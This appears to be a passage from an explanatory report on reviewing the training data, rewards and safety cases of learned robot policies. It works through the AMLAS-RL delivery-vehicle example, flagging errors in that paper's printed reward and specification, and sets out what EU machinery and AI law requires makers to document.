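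This is probably the paper's most useful result for safety. The policy trained on wrong labels scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, so a developer could have approved it. If the two objects had been medicines, it would have picked up the wrong one more often than the right one when the request didn't match the scene. Reviewers can run the same test on any policy that follows instructions.

The results on real robots are less certain because each is based on only 40 or 80 runs. Relabelling seems to work better than removal, which also discards valid movements. The robot put an object down successfully in 50% of runs without the audit, 40% after removal and 65% after relabelling, but these figures are based on only 20 runs each.

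Removing or relabelling the three recordings would not fully repair the stove dataset, because it would still lack an example of the right response to "turn off the stove" when the burner is already off. Someone would have to record one, as with the missing refusal examples.

Some developers let a vision-language model rewrite the instructions instead. *MolmoAct2* gave one a sample of images from each recording along with the original instruction. This raised the share of distinct instructions from 22% to 46%, but that figure doesn't show whether the new instructions are accurate. Rewriting can also remove information that matters for safety. *RoboAtom* avoids changing "turn on the stove" to "rotate the knob", which could also describe turning it off.

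### Ranking demonstrations by usefulness

Most automated data review looks for recordings that make a policy less successful. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each recording by its contribution to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where S is the situation, A is the action and H is again entropy. The score is high when the dataset contains varied actions but each situation makes the action predictable. It tends to rank skilled operators above clumsy ones. On one real task, though, a policy trained on all the recordings did slightly better than one trained on the top-ranked half.

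This formula doesn't include the instruction, so the three stove recordings would keep their scores if their labels were changed. Force affects the score only if it makes the action less predictable. An operator who always hands over a cup violently can be as predictable as one who is always gentle. Hejna and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can favour recordings with long pauses, because a robot that isn't moving is easy to predict.

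Influence functions estimate how a policy would change if one recording were missing from its training data. Suppose a policy learns only the speed at which an arm brings a cup towards a person, and training sets that speed to the average of five recordings. Four operators moved the arm at 0.2 metres per second and one at 1.2, so the policy moves it at 0.4.

| Recording removed | Speed after retraining | Speed estimated by influence function |
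|---|---|---|
| One of the slow ones | 0.45 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| The fast one | 0.20 m/s | 0.24 m/s |

The influence function gives these estimates without retraining, by calculating how the policy would change if a recording had slightly less weight in training. This saves a lot of time when there are thousands of recordings and each training run takes days.

The ranking depends on what the reviewer measures. The fast recording stands out if the reviewer measures speed. But suppose the reviewer measures whether the person ends up with the cup, and people can take it at any speed up to 0.5 metres per second. Removing any one recording then doesn't change the result, so the fast recording would look as harmless as the others, although it doubled the robot's speed.

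In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) score recordings by their effect on the trained policy's success. They run the policy (25 times in the experiments on a real arm) and work out which recordings made its actions more likely. A recording gains credit when those actions came from a successful run and loses credit when they came from a failed one.

In one experiment, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different movement if another book lay on top. The simpler movement appeared more often in recordings with a white background, so the policy often used it when the background was white, even with another book on top, and the upper book fell. Keeping the half of the recordings that CUPID ranked highest raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. The mutual-information method hardly helped, because it favoured the simpler and more predictable movement.

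*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a related method that trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, so it needs examples of both. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead ranks recordings by how much they help a policy reproduce a small set of examples chosen to represent the desired behaviour. A reviewer could choose gentle examples for that set, although the reported experiments concern task performance.

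### Whether data chosen for success is also safer

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would select recordings for task success and count injuries, damage or excessive forces before and after the selection. The closest evidence comes from *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), which added damage estimates to two robot simulators. Each object starts with 100 health points and loses some when it gets too hot or wet, or when the force on it exceeds a limit.

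In simulation, a policy trained on all their recordings wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but in only 35% of runs did every object keep more than 95 points. The researchers then tried two policies on a real arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. Each policy had 20 runs:

| Training data | Task completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
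|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without showing operators the damage | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| All recordings except those with damage | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The two policies completed the tasks about equally often, so a developer who compared only success rates would have had little reason to prefer the safer one. Part of the improvement may have come from better recordings rather than the filter, because the second dataset also included recordings by operators who could see the damage as it happened. The experiment covered damage to objects, not injuries to people.

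Success and safety can also improve together. In simulated handovers from a person to a mobile robot, *MobileH2R* (2025) reports that leaving obstacle avoidance out of the demonstrations lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and raised the rate of contact with the person from 10.9% to 16.1%. Touching the person counted as a failure in that study, as the falling book probably did in CUPID's. Choosing data for success should therefore reduce dangers that count as failures, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce other dangers.

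A reviewer could also rank recordings directly by their effect on safety. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included broken safety limits in an influence score and tested it on six small simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole and heating a building. They added faulty demonstrations and checked whether the score could pick them out. It beat an ordinary influence function in 18 of 24 comparisons, but each result averages only three training runs and some vary widely. For a pendulum, detection was perfect when 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, but close to guessing when 15% were.

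Measuring the danger in the recordings themselves is simpler. *DiscoDemo* (2026) does this for simulated demonstrations by measuring the contact force between the robot and anything it shouldn't touch. For real demonstrations, somebody would have to fit a force sensor before recording.

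## A safety case for a delivery vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

Reviews of rewards and data can find particular faults, but somebody still has to decide whether the finished robot is safe enough to use. In safety-critical engineering, developers often justify that decision with a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for a delivery vehicle in an empty warehouse would not cover the same vehicle in a hospital corridor.

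*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, developed at the University of York, for building safety cases for systems that use machine learning. The method was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle passed its developers' tests but failed to meet two of its three safety requirements when it started near an obstacle. The paper's specification also contains several errors, including a reward formula that, as printed, rewards the vehicle for crashing.

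### How the argument fits together

An AMLAS safety case starts from the claim that the learned component meets its safety requirements. Developers support this with narrower claims, for example that the training data was adequate and that the model passed independent tests. For each narrower claim, they cite a document or test result that a reviewer can inspect.

Developers also have to state their assumptions. One is that the safety requirements are correct, because AMLAS leaves checking them to the safety case for the whole system. A vehicle could therefore meet every requirement and still be too dangerous if the requirements allowed too many crashes.

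AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages of the original method:

| Stage | Main work | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Choose the safety requirements for the learned component | Three requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Put them in terms that engineers can train and test for | No change needed, since the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plan the training and the tests | 500 training runs, 1,000 internal tests and a hidden verification plan |
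| 4. Model learning | Write the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests | Passed |
| 5. Verification | Have a separate team test the policy | Failed for starts near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Test the policy as part of the complete system | Not reached |

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one.

Reinforcement learning changes the third stage most. This stage produces datasets when a system learns from labelled examples, but in reinforcement learning the simulator generates the data while the policy acts. The developers therefore write a training plan and have to justify their choice of simulator. Imrie and colleagues carry over four requirements for data. The simulated sensor readings should match those of the real system (relevance), the physics should be right (accuracy), the simulation should cover the conditions the robot will meet (completeness),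 and training should return to important situations often enough (balance).

The vehicle's requirements also have to describe behaviour over whole missions. Unlike a labelled image, which has a right answer, a single action such as turning left is rarely safe or unsafe on its own.

### The vehicle and its three requirements

The vehicle has two driven wheels and has to reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all placed at random. The zones stand for anything that could gradually damage the goods, such as radiation or magnetism. The vehicle receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

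| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal before the energy runs out | In at least 60% of missions |
| Stay out of unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps inside them |
| Avoid the obstacle | Collisions in at most 10% of missions |

The 20-step limit came from a hazard study, which found that about 20 steps or more in total could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter partly because people recovering a damaged vehicle would be at risk. Imrie and colleagues don't explain why a 10% collision rate, or about one crash a day at ten deliveries a day, would be acceptable.

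### Where the reward is recorded

The developers write the reward function in the fourth stage and record it in a development log, along with the design of the policy and the software they used. Imrie and colleagues consider logging the reward essential. If a later test reveals reward hacking, the log helps the developers see whether the reward, or the requirements behind it, left something out. Hawkins and colleagues want such a log to justify each key decision as well as list it. For a reward, this would mean recording why the penalty for a collision is 10 points and which other values the developers tried.

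The vehicle's reward at each step, as the text describes it, is

β × (distance by which the vehicle came closer to the goal) − penalty

The penalty is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. Moving away from the goal makes the first part of the reward negative, so driving back and forth earns nothing.

AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several policies with different rewards and keep the one that does best in the internal tests. Imrie and colleagues warn against treating the reward as a measure of safety. The reward can show whether the policy is still learning, but the tests have to measure each requirement separately.

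### Why a separate team hides its tests

The verification team knows the safety requirements but doesn't show its test plan to the developers while they are building the policy. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the verification team's job is to find realistic conditions in which the model breaks, which calls for a different attitude from building one that works. If the developers knew the test cases, they could train on them and produce a model that passes those cases but fails in similar situations. How independent the two teams should be depends on how critical the component is.

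Random tests can easily miss a rare dangerous situation. In the vehicle example, the verification team ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes a matching task that places objects in a 3-metre square. The ring between those two distances covers about 1.7% of the square, so 1,000 random trials would include only about 17 such starts. Even if the vehicle failed in all of them, the overall success rate would fall by only about one percentage point.

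A hidden test loses some of its value once the vehicle fails it, because the developers then know that starts near the obstacle are a problem and can train on them. The next verification plan should therefore include a situation they haven't seen, such as a goal surrounded by unsafe zones.

### The results

The verification team also ran 500 random trials. For a technique called model checking, it recorded another 5,000 trials and used them to build a simplified model of the probability of moving from one situation to another. A program called PRISM then calculated how likely each outcome was.

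| Measure | Internal test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Neither (calculated) | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy met all three requirements in the internal test but failed two of them near the obstacle, the requirements for reaching the goal and for unsafe zones. They recommend returning to the third stage to reconsider the training and testing plans.

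The pass and fail results are less certain than they look because the success rates are so close to the 60% limit. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would still reach the goal in at least 600 of 1,000 trials more than a quarter of the time. The vehicle succeeded in 602 trials, but it would have needed about 626 successes for 95% confidence that its true rate was at least 60%. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain. The vehicle reached the goal in 144 of 250 trials there, and a policy that succeeded exactly 60% of the time would do that badly or worse in about a quarter of such tests.

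The collision result near the obstacle is also uncertain. Nineteen collisions in 250 trials are compatible with a true rate of more than 11%, which would violate the third requirement too. The internal figure of 7.56% would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, so either the number of trials was different or the team calculated the percentage in some other way.

Despite its 5,000 trials, model checking can't reveal an error in the simulated physics, because its probabilities come from runs in the same simulator. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that a simplified model like this still represents the behaviour of the original.

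Most of the unsuccessful missions didn't end in a crash. A trial ended when the vehicle reached the goal, hit the obstacle or ran out of energy, so the vehicle must have run out of energy in about a third of missions. In the internal test, vehicles that reached the goal had 161 units of energy left on average, which means they took about 89 steps. Those that ran out of energy had nearly three times as many steps to get there, so many of them were probably stuck rather than slow. A reviewer could check this by watching a few of those runs.

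### Averages and a limit for every mission

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones has no probability attached, so it applies to every mission, but all the published results for it are averages. If a vehicle spends 5 steps in the zones on each of nine missions and 110 on the tenth, its average is 15.5, almost the same as the average with random starts, but the tenth mission exceeds the limit by 90 steps.

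An average of 15.94 steps is consistent with every mission spending fewer than 20 steps in the zones, but also with about three-quarters of missions spending 21 steps there and the rest spending none. The passing result therefore doesn't show that the vehicle met the requirement.

The failing result is conclusive, because an average of 23.48 steps means that at least one mission exceeded 20. This makes the result for unsafe zones the most convincing failure in the study, although the test was aimed at collisions. The reward function is a possible cause. The penalty for hitting the obstacle equals the penalty for 100 steps in a zone, so the policy may have learned to steer well clear of the obstacle even if this took it through a zone. Imrie and colleagues don't test this explanation.

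The team could easily fix the reporting by counting the missions that exceeded 20 steps. A single such mission would violate the requirement as written. Even with none in 500 trials, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, so it would be more realistic to set a maximum share of missions that can exceed 20 steps, just as the other two requirements set maximum shares.

### Reading the specification line by line

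Several lines of the published specification don't mean what Imrie and colleagues evidently intended:

| Line | Meaning as printed | Probable intention |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has to avoid hitting the obstacle "with probability of 0.1" | It has to avoid a collision in only 10% of missions | Collisions in at most 10% |
| Reward = progress − cost, where the cost of a collision is −10 | A crash adds 10 points | A crash subtracts 10 points |
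| Status 2 = collided, 3 = reached the goal; status 2 must have a probability of at least 0.6, and status 3 at most 0.1 | The vehicle must crash in at least 60% of missions and arrive in at most 10% | The reverse |
| Status 0 applies whenever the vehicle is not at the goal | A vehicle in a zone has two statuses at once | Status 0 applies only outside the zones and before a collision |
| The vehicle has reached the goal when its distance is exactly 0 | It almost never arrives | It arrives within a small radius |

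The sign error is easy to miss because both "cost" and "−10" look like penalties. It becomes obvious when a reviewer calculates the reward for a few invented missions. Suppose the vehicle starts 2 metres from the goal, β is 1, and a training run lasts up to 500 steps, as it did in the example.

| Mission | Reward as printed | Reward as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal and avoids every zone | 2 | 2 |
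| Drives 1 metre towards the goal, then crashes | 11 | −9 |
| Gets 1 metre closer and spends 500 steps in an unsafe zone | 51 | −49 |

The printed formula rewards crashing more than arriving, and sitting in an unsafe zone more than either. But the trained vehicle reached the goal in about 60% of trials and spent only about 16 steps in the zones. Imrie and colleagues also report that collisions accumulated much more slowly than successes during training. The text describes the cost as a deterrent, so the formula is almost certainly misprinted and the vehicle trained on a different reward. Running these three missions through the reward code in the paper's linked repository would show whether that is right.

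The swapped status numbers are probably a printing error as well. A sentence below the properties treats status 2 as reaching the goal, which suggests the mistake is in the list of statuses. The reported results also fit the intended meaning, since PRISM calculated 60.4% for arrivals and 5.8% for collisions, close to what the team counted in the random trials.

The same swap would have been more dangerous than a wrong sign in the reward if it had been in the file that PRISM checked. A vehicle trained on the wrong reward would have crashed or parked in the zones, and almost any test would have exposed the error. But an error in the test can hide the danger. With the numbers swapped, a vehicle that crashed in 70% of missions and arrived in 5% would have passed both checks.

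Another problem with the printed property for unsafe zones is that it counts steps in the zones until the vehicle reaches status 2. PRISM normally gives an infinite answer if the event that ends the count may never happen, and neither a collision nor an arrival is certain. Imrie and colleagues report 17.52 steps, so the version they ran presumably stopped counting at the end of each mission.

These errors may not have affected the vehicle, but reviewers use a safety case's documents to decide whether to trust a system. An engineer who copied the printed reward into a new project would train a vehicle to drive toward the obstacle.

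### Problems with the intended reward

Even with the sign corrected, the reward doesn't match the requirements. One check that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards compares driving with staying parked. If β is 1 and the goal is 2 metres away, a completed trip earns 2 points, a crash halfway earns −9 and staying put outside the zones earns 0. Driving then scores at least as well as staying put at any crash rate up to 18%, although the requirement allows only 10%. The collision penalty would have to be 19 points to lower that limit to 10%.

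The reward doesn't include the 20-step limit. It deducts 0.1 points for the 21st step in a zone, the same as for the first, so it doesn't specifically train the policy to leave before the limit.

The reward also doesn't penalise delay, and the policy can't respond when the vehicle is running out of energy because the 48 sensor readings don't include the energy level. Imrie and colleagues let training runs last up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply would last, so that the policy would explore more. A vehicle that arrived after 300 steps would therefore earn its full reward in training but count as a failure in the tests.

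The reward may encourage the vehicle to stop short of its goal. The vehicle earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses the same amount over ten steps in a zone. With a metre to go and no way around the zones, it could score best by waiting outside them until its energy ran out. This might explain some of the missions that ended with neither an arrival nor a crash, but nobody has published the runs that would confirm it.

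The paper doesn't give the value of β, which matters for all these calculations. It calls β a "discount factor", but here β only converts metres into points. The name comes from the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, which uses the same formula.

The documentation also lists a bonus for reaching the goal, which the paper's formula omits. If the team left that bonus on, finishing earned more reward, and the crash risk acceptable under the reward function would be even higher than 18%. The standard version of this task has no penalty for hitting the obstacle, so the team must have added one. A developer who used the standard task unchanged would train a vehicle with no direct incentive to avoid the obstacle.

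### Asking questions instead of making claims

A safety case begins with the claim that the system is safe enough, which can tempt its writers to look for supporting evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework that replaces the narrower claims with questions. Its three main goals are readiness for real conditions, management of risk, and human control, which are divided into ten subgoals with 17 questions in total. Developers must support each answer with evidence, which they select from a list or describe in their own words.

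Two of the researchers applied the questions to their work on small drones. One works on avoiding obstacles and keeping drones apart, and the other on battery use and routes. An outside expert applied the questions to small ground vehicles. One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike its training data. The developer working on obstacle avoidance described measuring how far each new observation lies from that data and raising an alert when readings pass preset thresholds. The developer working on routes answered with a question mark and assumed that the drone would already have some way of detecting anomalies.

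The question mark shows a reviewer where evidence is missing. In a conventional safety case, the same assumption might have been written as a supporting claim. But the printed answers describe features, some only planned, and contain no test results, so they can't show whether an alert would come early enough to prevent a collision.

SAFE-RL covers questions that the York example hardly touches, such as whether a person can take control and whether the system records enough to explain a failure afterwards. SAFE-RL alone would not have revealed that the York vehicle spent 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, because finding that required a test that compared a measurement with a limit. A team could combine the two methods, using the SAFE-RL questions to find gaps in its plans and a hidden test to find failures in the trained policy. Dearstyne and colleagues tried their questions with only three people,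 two of them co-authors, and report no comparison with teams that didn't use the questions.

### From the simulator to a robot arm

Imrie and colleagues state that Safety-Gymnasium captures their vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is possible only because the vehicle exists only in that simulation. For a physical robot, the developers would have to show how closely the simulation matches the machine. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task on a physical robot such as the Husky, a wheeled research vehicle. They also mention an earlier safety case for a learned component on the Quanser QCar, a small physical car. Its developers applied only three of the AMLAS stages, after the component existed.

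The University of York team's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes related work on an industrial robot arm. The arm is meant to identify, pick up and move objects inside a mock glovebox, a sealed compartment in which workers normally handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Before setting safety requirements, the researchers listed how each of the arm's functions could fail and how severe the effects would be. They then studied the hazards that the learned policy could add.

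*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) lists as requirements handling objects safely and keeping the glovebox intact. The team reproduced the arm, its two-fingered gripper and its two cameras in the Gazebo simulator so that the policy could train there. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how accurately the physics is simulated and how closely the simulated glovebox resembles the real one. Hawkins and colleagues had already cited Gazebo as a simulator whose results can differ greatly from a physical robot's, because it may not account properly for sensor noise. They also consider wear and friction hard to simulate, which matters for an arm that must hold small objects without dropping them.

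In June 2025 Imrie and Stefanakos promised to apply AMLAS more fully to the arm within months. The team doesn't appear to have published test results for the arm, so the only detailed numbers from AMLAS-RL still come from the simulated vehicle.

Imrie told an industry forum that testing systems until they fail is invaluable because it helps developers show that they understand how a system behaves. The glovebox is an obvious candidate for such a test, because the team's hazard analysis assumes that somebody has untangled the objects before the arm picks them up. A verification team could leave two of them tangled and measure how hard the arm pulls.

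## What European law asks makers to document and check

Imrie and colleagues chose what to document about their simulated vehicle, but EU law requires a company that sells robots in the European Union to keep records of how it made the machine safe. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems in general and comes closest to requiring a review of rewards and training data. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers machines, including industrial robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), then stopped the AI Act's main requirements from applying directly to machinery. Those requirements will now apply to robots only through rules that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

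### Training data and goals in the AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. AI built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body has to assess the product.

Article 10 requires training datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could endanger people's health or safety. A summary by the law firm CMS lists data governance appropriate to the system's intended purpose as the first criterion, so a dataset that is adequate for one robot could be inadequate for another.

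Article 10 gives a reviewer good reason to look for errors, such as mislabelled stove recordings, and gaps, such as missing examples of refusing to hand a baby a knife. It is less helpful with bad habits such as rolling stops, because recordings of them may be accurate and representative of how people drive. To catch these, somebody first has to decide which behaviour the data should represent.

Article 10 is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning. As the Omnibus rewords it, the article applies its quality criteria to training, validation and testing datasets "whenever such data sets are used". A policy that learns to walk in simulation may use no recordings. The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which seems to include simulated runs, but it's unclear what would make a simulated fall "free of errors". The York team's criteria for simulators,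 such as accurate physics and realistic sensor readings, would be a sensible interpretation, though the Act doesn't mention them.

The provision closest to reward review is in Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. According to the European Commission's copy of the list, *Annex 4*, developers must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. They must also document their main design choices, the reasons for those choices, and any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act.

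For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the most direct answer is the reward function with its weights. But a company might write only that its robot is optimised to walk steadily at the commanded speed. That description could fit both the reward that made DrEureka's robot run well and one that made it fall, so a reviewer would learn very little from it.

### Documenting a bad reward accurately

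Even a complete description doesn't show that a reward is sound. In the cup example, a company could accurately record the reward with the weaker force penalty, and that reward would still favour the violent handover. A reviewer could find the problem from the record, but only by doing the calculation.

To support a claim that the reward is sound, the company would need to add evidence, such as the returns of safe and dangerous runs and the forces measured in tests. The AI Act's requirements on risk management and robustness give a reviewer grounds to ask for this evidence, but they don't prescribe any particular calculation.

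The description can also be wrong, as the delivery vehicle's published formula almost certainly was. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the description and the code that calculated the reward during training.

### Which learned systems need outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes motor vehicles, so Tesla's cars come under other rules.

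Makers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require outside assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system, not the whole robot.

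A safety function carries out a protective measure meant to reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody approaches would be a safety function, but a policy that only decides what order to stack boxes in probably wouldn't.

It's less clear whether "self-evolving" covers robot policies that stop learning before the robot goes on sale, as many do. One consultancy, Cristal Standards (2025), interprets the term to include them, arguing that training is itself a form of evolution and that a trained model can be unpredictable even if it has stopped learning. But parts of the Machinery Regulation seem to be written for machines that keep learning. For example, it requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market.

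A self-evolving, autonomous machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If software performs its safety functions, the machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

Makers of learned safety systems can choose among three assessment procedures, all involving an authorised outside body. In one, EU type-examination, the body reviews the technical documentation and tests a representative machine. The certificate lasts at most five years, and changes that might affect compliance need further approval. A maker that retrained a certified policy might therefore need further approval even if the robot's hardware stayed the same. Makers of some other machines, such as certain saws, can avoid outside assessment by following a suitable standard in full, but this exemption doesn't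 cover learned safety systems.

### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them by a year and moved machinery to a separate list of products. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products on that list, and they do not include Article 10 or Annex IV.

| Date | Change for robots |
|---|---|
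| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and machinery moves to the separate list |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new machinery requirements on high-risk AI to apply |

The Commission has to write those new requirements. They must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its rules on data, documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and provide a consistent level of protection. The Commission doesn't have to copy the Act's wording, so it could keep the phrase about what a system is designed to optimise for, ask explicitly for the reward function or use vaguer wording.

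If the Commission uses all the time it has, robots will be subject to the Machinery Regulation for about eighteen months before the AI requirements apply. The Omnibus also lets member states allow tests of such AI systems in real-world conditions once they have adopted detailed rules. These tests could reveal problems with a learned policy that a simulator misses.

### A warehouse robot with a learned walk

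Suppose a company sells a two-legged robot that carries boxes in a warehouse. Its walking policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and no longer changes. Its emergency stop is a button connected to a conventional circuit.

Since the emergency stop isn't learned, it doesn't need the outside assessment required for self-evolving systems. It still has to halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. This is difficult for a robot that needs power to stay upright, because cutting the power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

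The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so the robot could kneel before switching off. But if the learned policy controls the kneeling, it would be part of the emergency stop, which is a safety function, and might need outside assessment. The company could instead use a conventional program for kneeling, but would have to show that the program works from any point in the robot's stride.

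Ordinary walking is harder to classify. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and this robot's stability depends on its policy. An assessor could reasonably treat balancing as a safety function. The company could reply that walking is just part of normal operation and that a fence protects people if the robot falls.

The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly, to include any component whose failure endangers people. The walking policy would probably meet that definition, but it would be high-risk only if the robot also required outside assessment. If the company's argument succeeded and nothing else in the robot required such an assessment, the policy wouldn't be high-risk and the new AI requirements wouldn't cover it, even though the robot could seriously injure someone if it fell.

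| Duty | Does it apply to the walking policy? | What a reviewer could learn about its training |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks, including foreseeable misuse | Yes | Little, unless the company chooses to examine the reward |
| Keep the robot stable and prevent dangerous control errors | Yes | Possible faults in the reward, if tests expose them |
| Describe the data, development, testing and validation | If it controls safety-related operations using sensor data | The training method and data, in general terms |
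| Provide safety-related source code or programming logic when an authority needs it | If the policy counts as safety-related software | How the installed policy works, but not necessarily its reward |
| Undergo outside assessment | If it is self-evolving and performs a safety function | What the technical file contains, and how a sample robot behaves |
| Meet the new AI requirements | If it is high-risk, by August 2028 | Probably the quality of the data and what the policy optimises for |

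The third duty comes from the Machinery Regulation's Annex IV (separate from the AI Act's Annex IV), which requires a description of the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations but doesn't mention what the system optimises for.

The duty to provide source code may not cover the reward function. The regulation defines source code as the version of the software currently installed on the product. A reward function runs during training and usually isn't installed on the robot, so an authority could receive all the installed code without seeing what the policy had learned to maximise. The term "programming logic" might cover more, but an authority that wants the reward function should request it explicitly.

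A warehouse operator that retrains the policy could also take on the maker's duties. This would happen if the maker hadn't planned the change, the new policy increased the risk, and the robot then needed certain extra protection, such as new measures to keep it stable. The operator would then be responsible for assessing the modified robot, which would be hard without the original reward function and test results.

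### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

A company can use technical standards to show that its robot complies with the law. If the EU has published a reference to a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a robot built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218:2025 is the current standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions, the second part of the standard limits the force and pressure on a person during contact with a robot. A technician can measure both without seeing the reward function or the training data, so passing such a test wouldn't show that the reward function is sound.

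ISO has also been developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Rules for stopping such robots safely would help with the kneeling problem. But a maker could meet a limit on how the robot falls and still use a reward that favours risky walking, so the reward would still need review.

Companies must assess risks even where no standard exists. Before the Omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised companies to base their assessments on existing technical standards and to consider the current state of science and technology, to avoid liability. That state of science arguably includes published methods for finding flaws in reward functions.

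### The burden on makers

According to its preamble, the Omnibus reduces the burden on makers mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready on time, which made compliance harder than expected, and because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might have imposed overlapping duties. *Machinery Regulation 2023 1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, also presents the move to a separate list as a way to avoid overlaps and inconsistent enforcement.

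The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would both have required a robot maker to assess risks and prepare technical documentation, with much of the same information in each. But the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to document what a system optimises for, so the change removed that requirement altogether. The Commission's new rules are supposed to restore the protection.

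Documenting a reward should cost a company little. The developers already have the code, and DrEureka's final reward for running fits on one line. Testing the policy's safety costs much more, but the company needs many of those tests anyway to show that the robot won't fall or hit somebody. For small companies, the Omnibus provides a simplified form for the AI Act's technical documentation, and the Commission could offer something similar for machinery. A useful form would need space for the reward's formula, weights and units, because a reviewer can't check the trade-offs without them.
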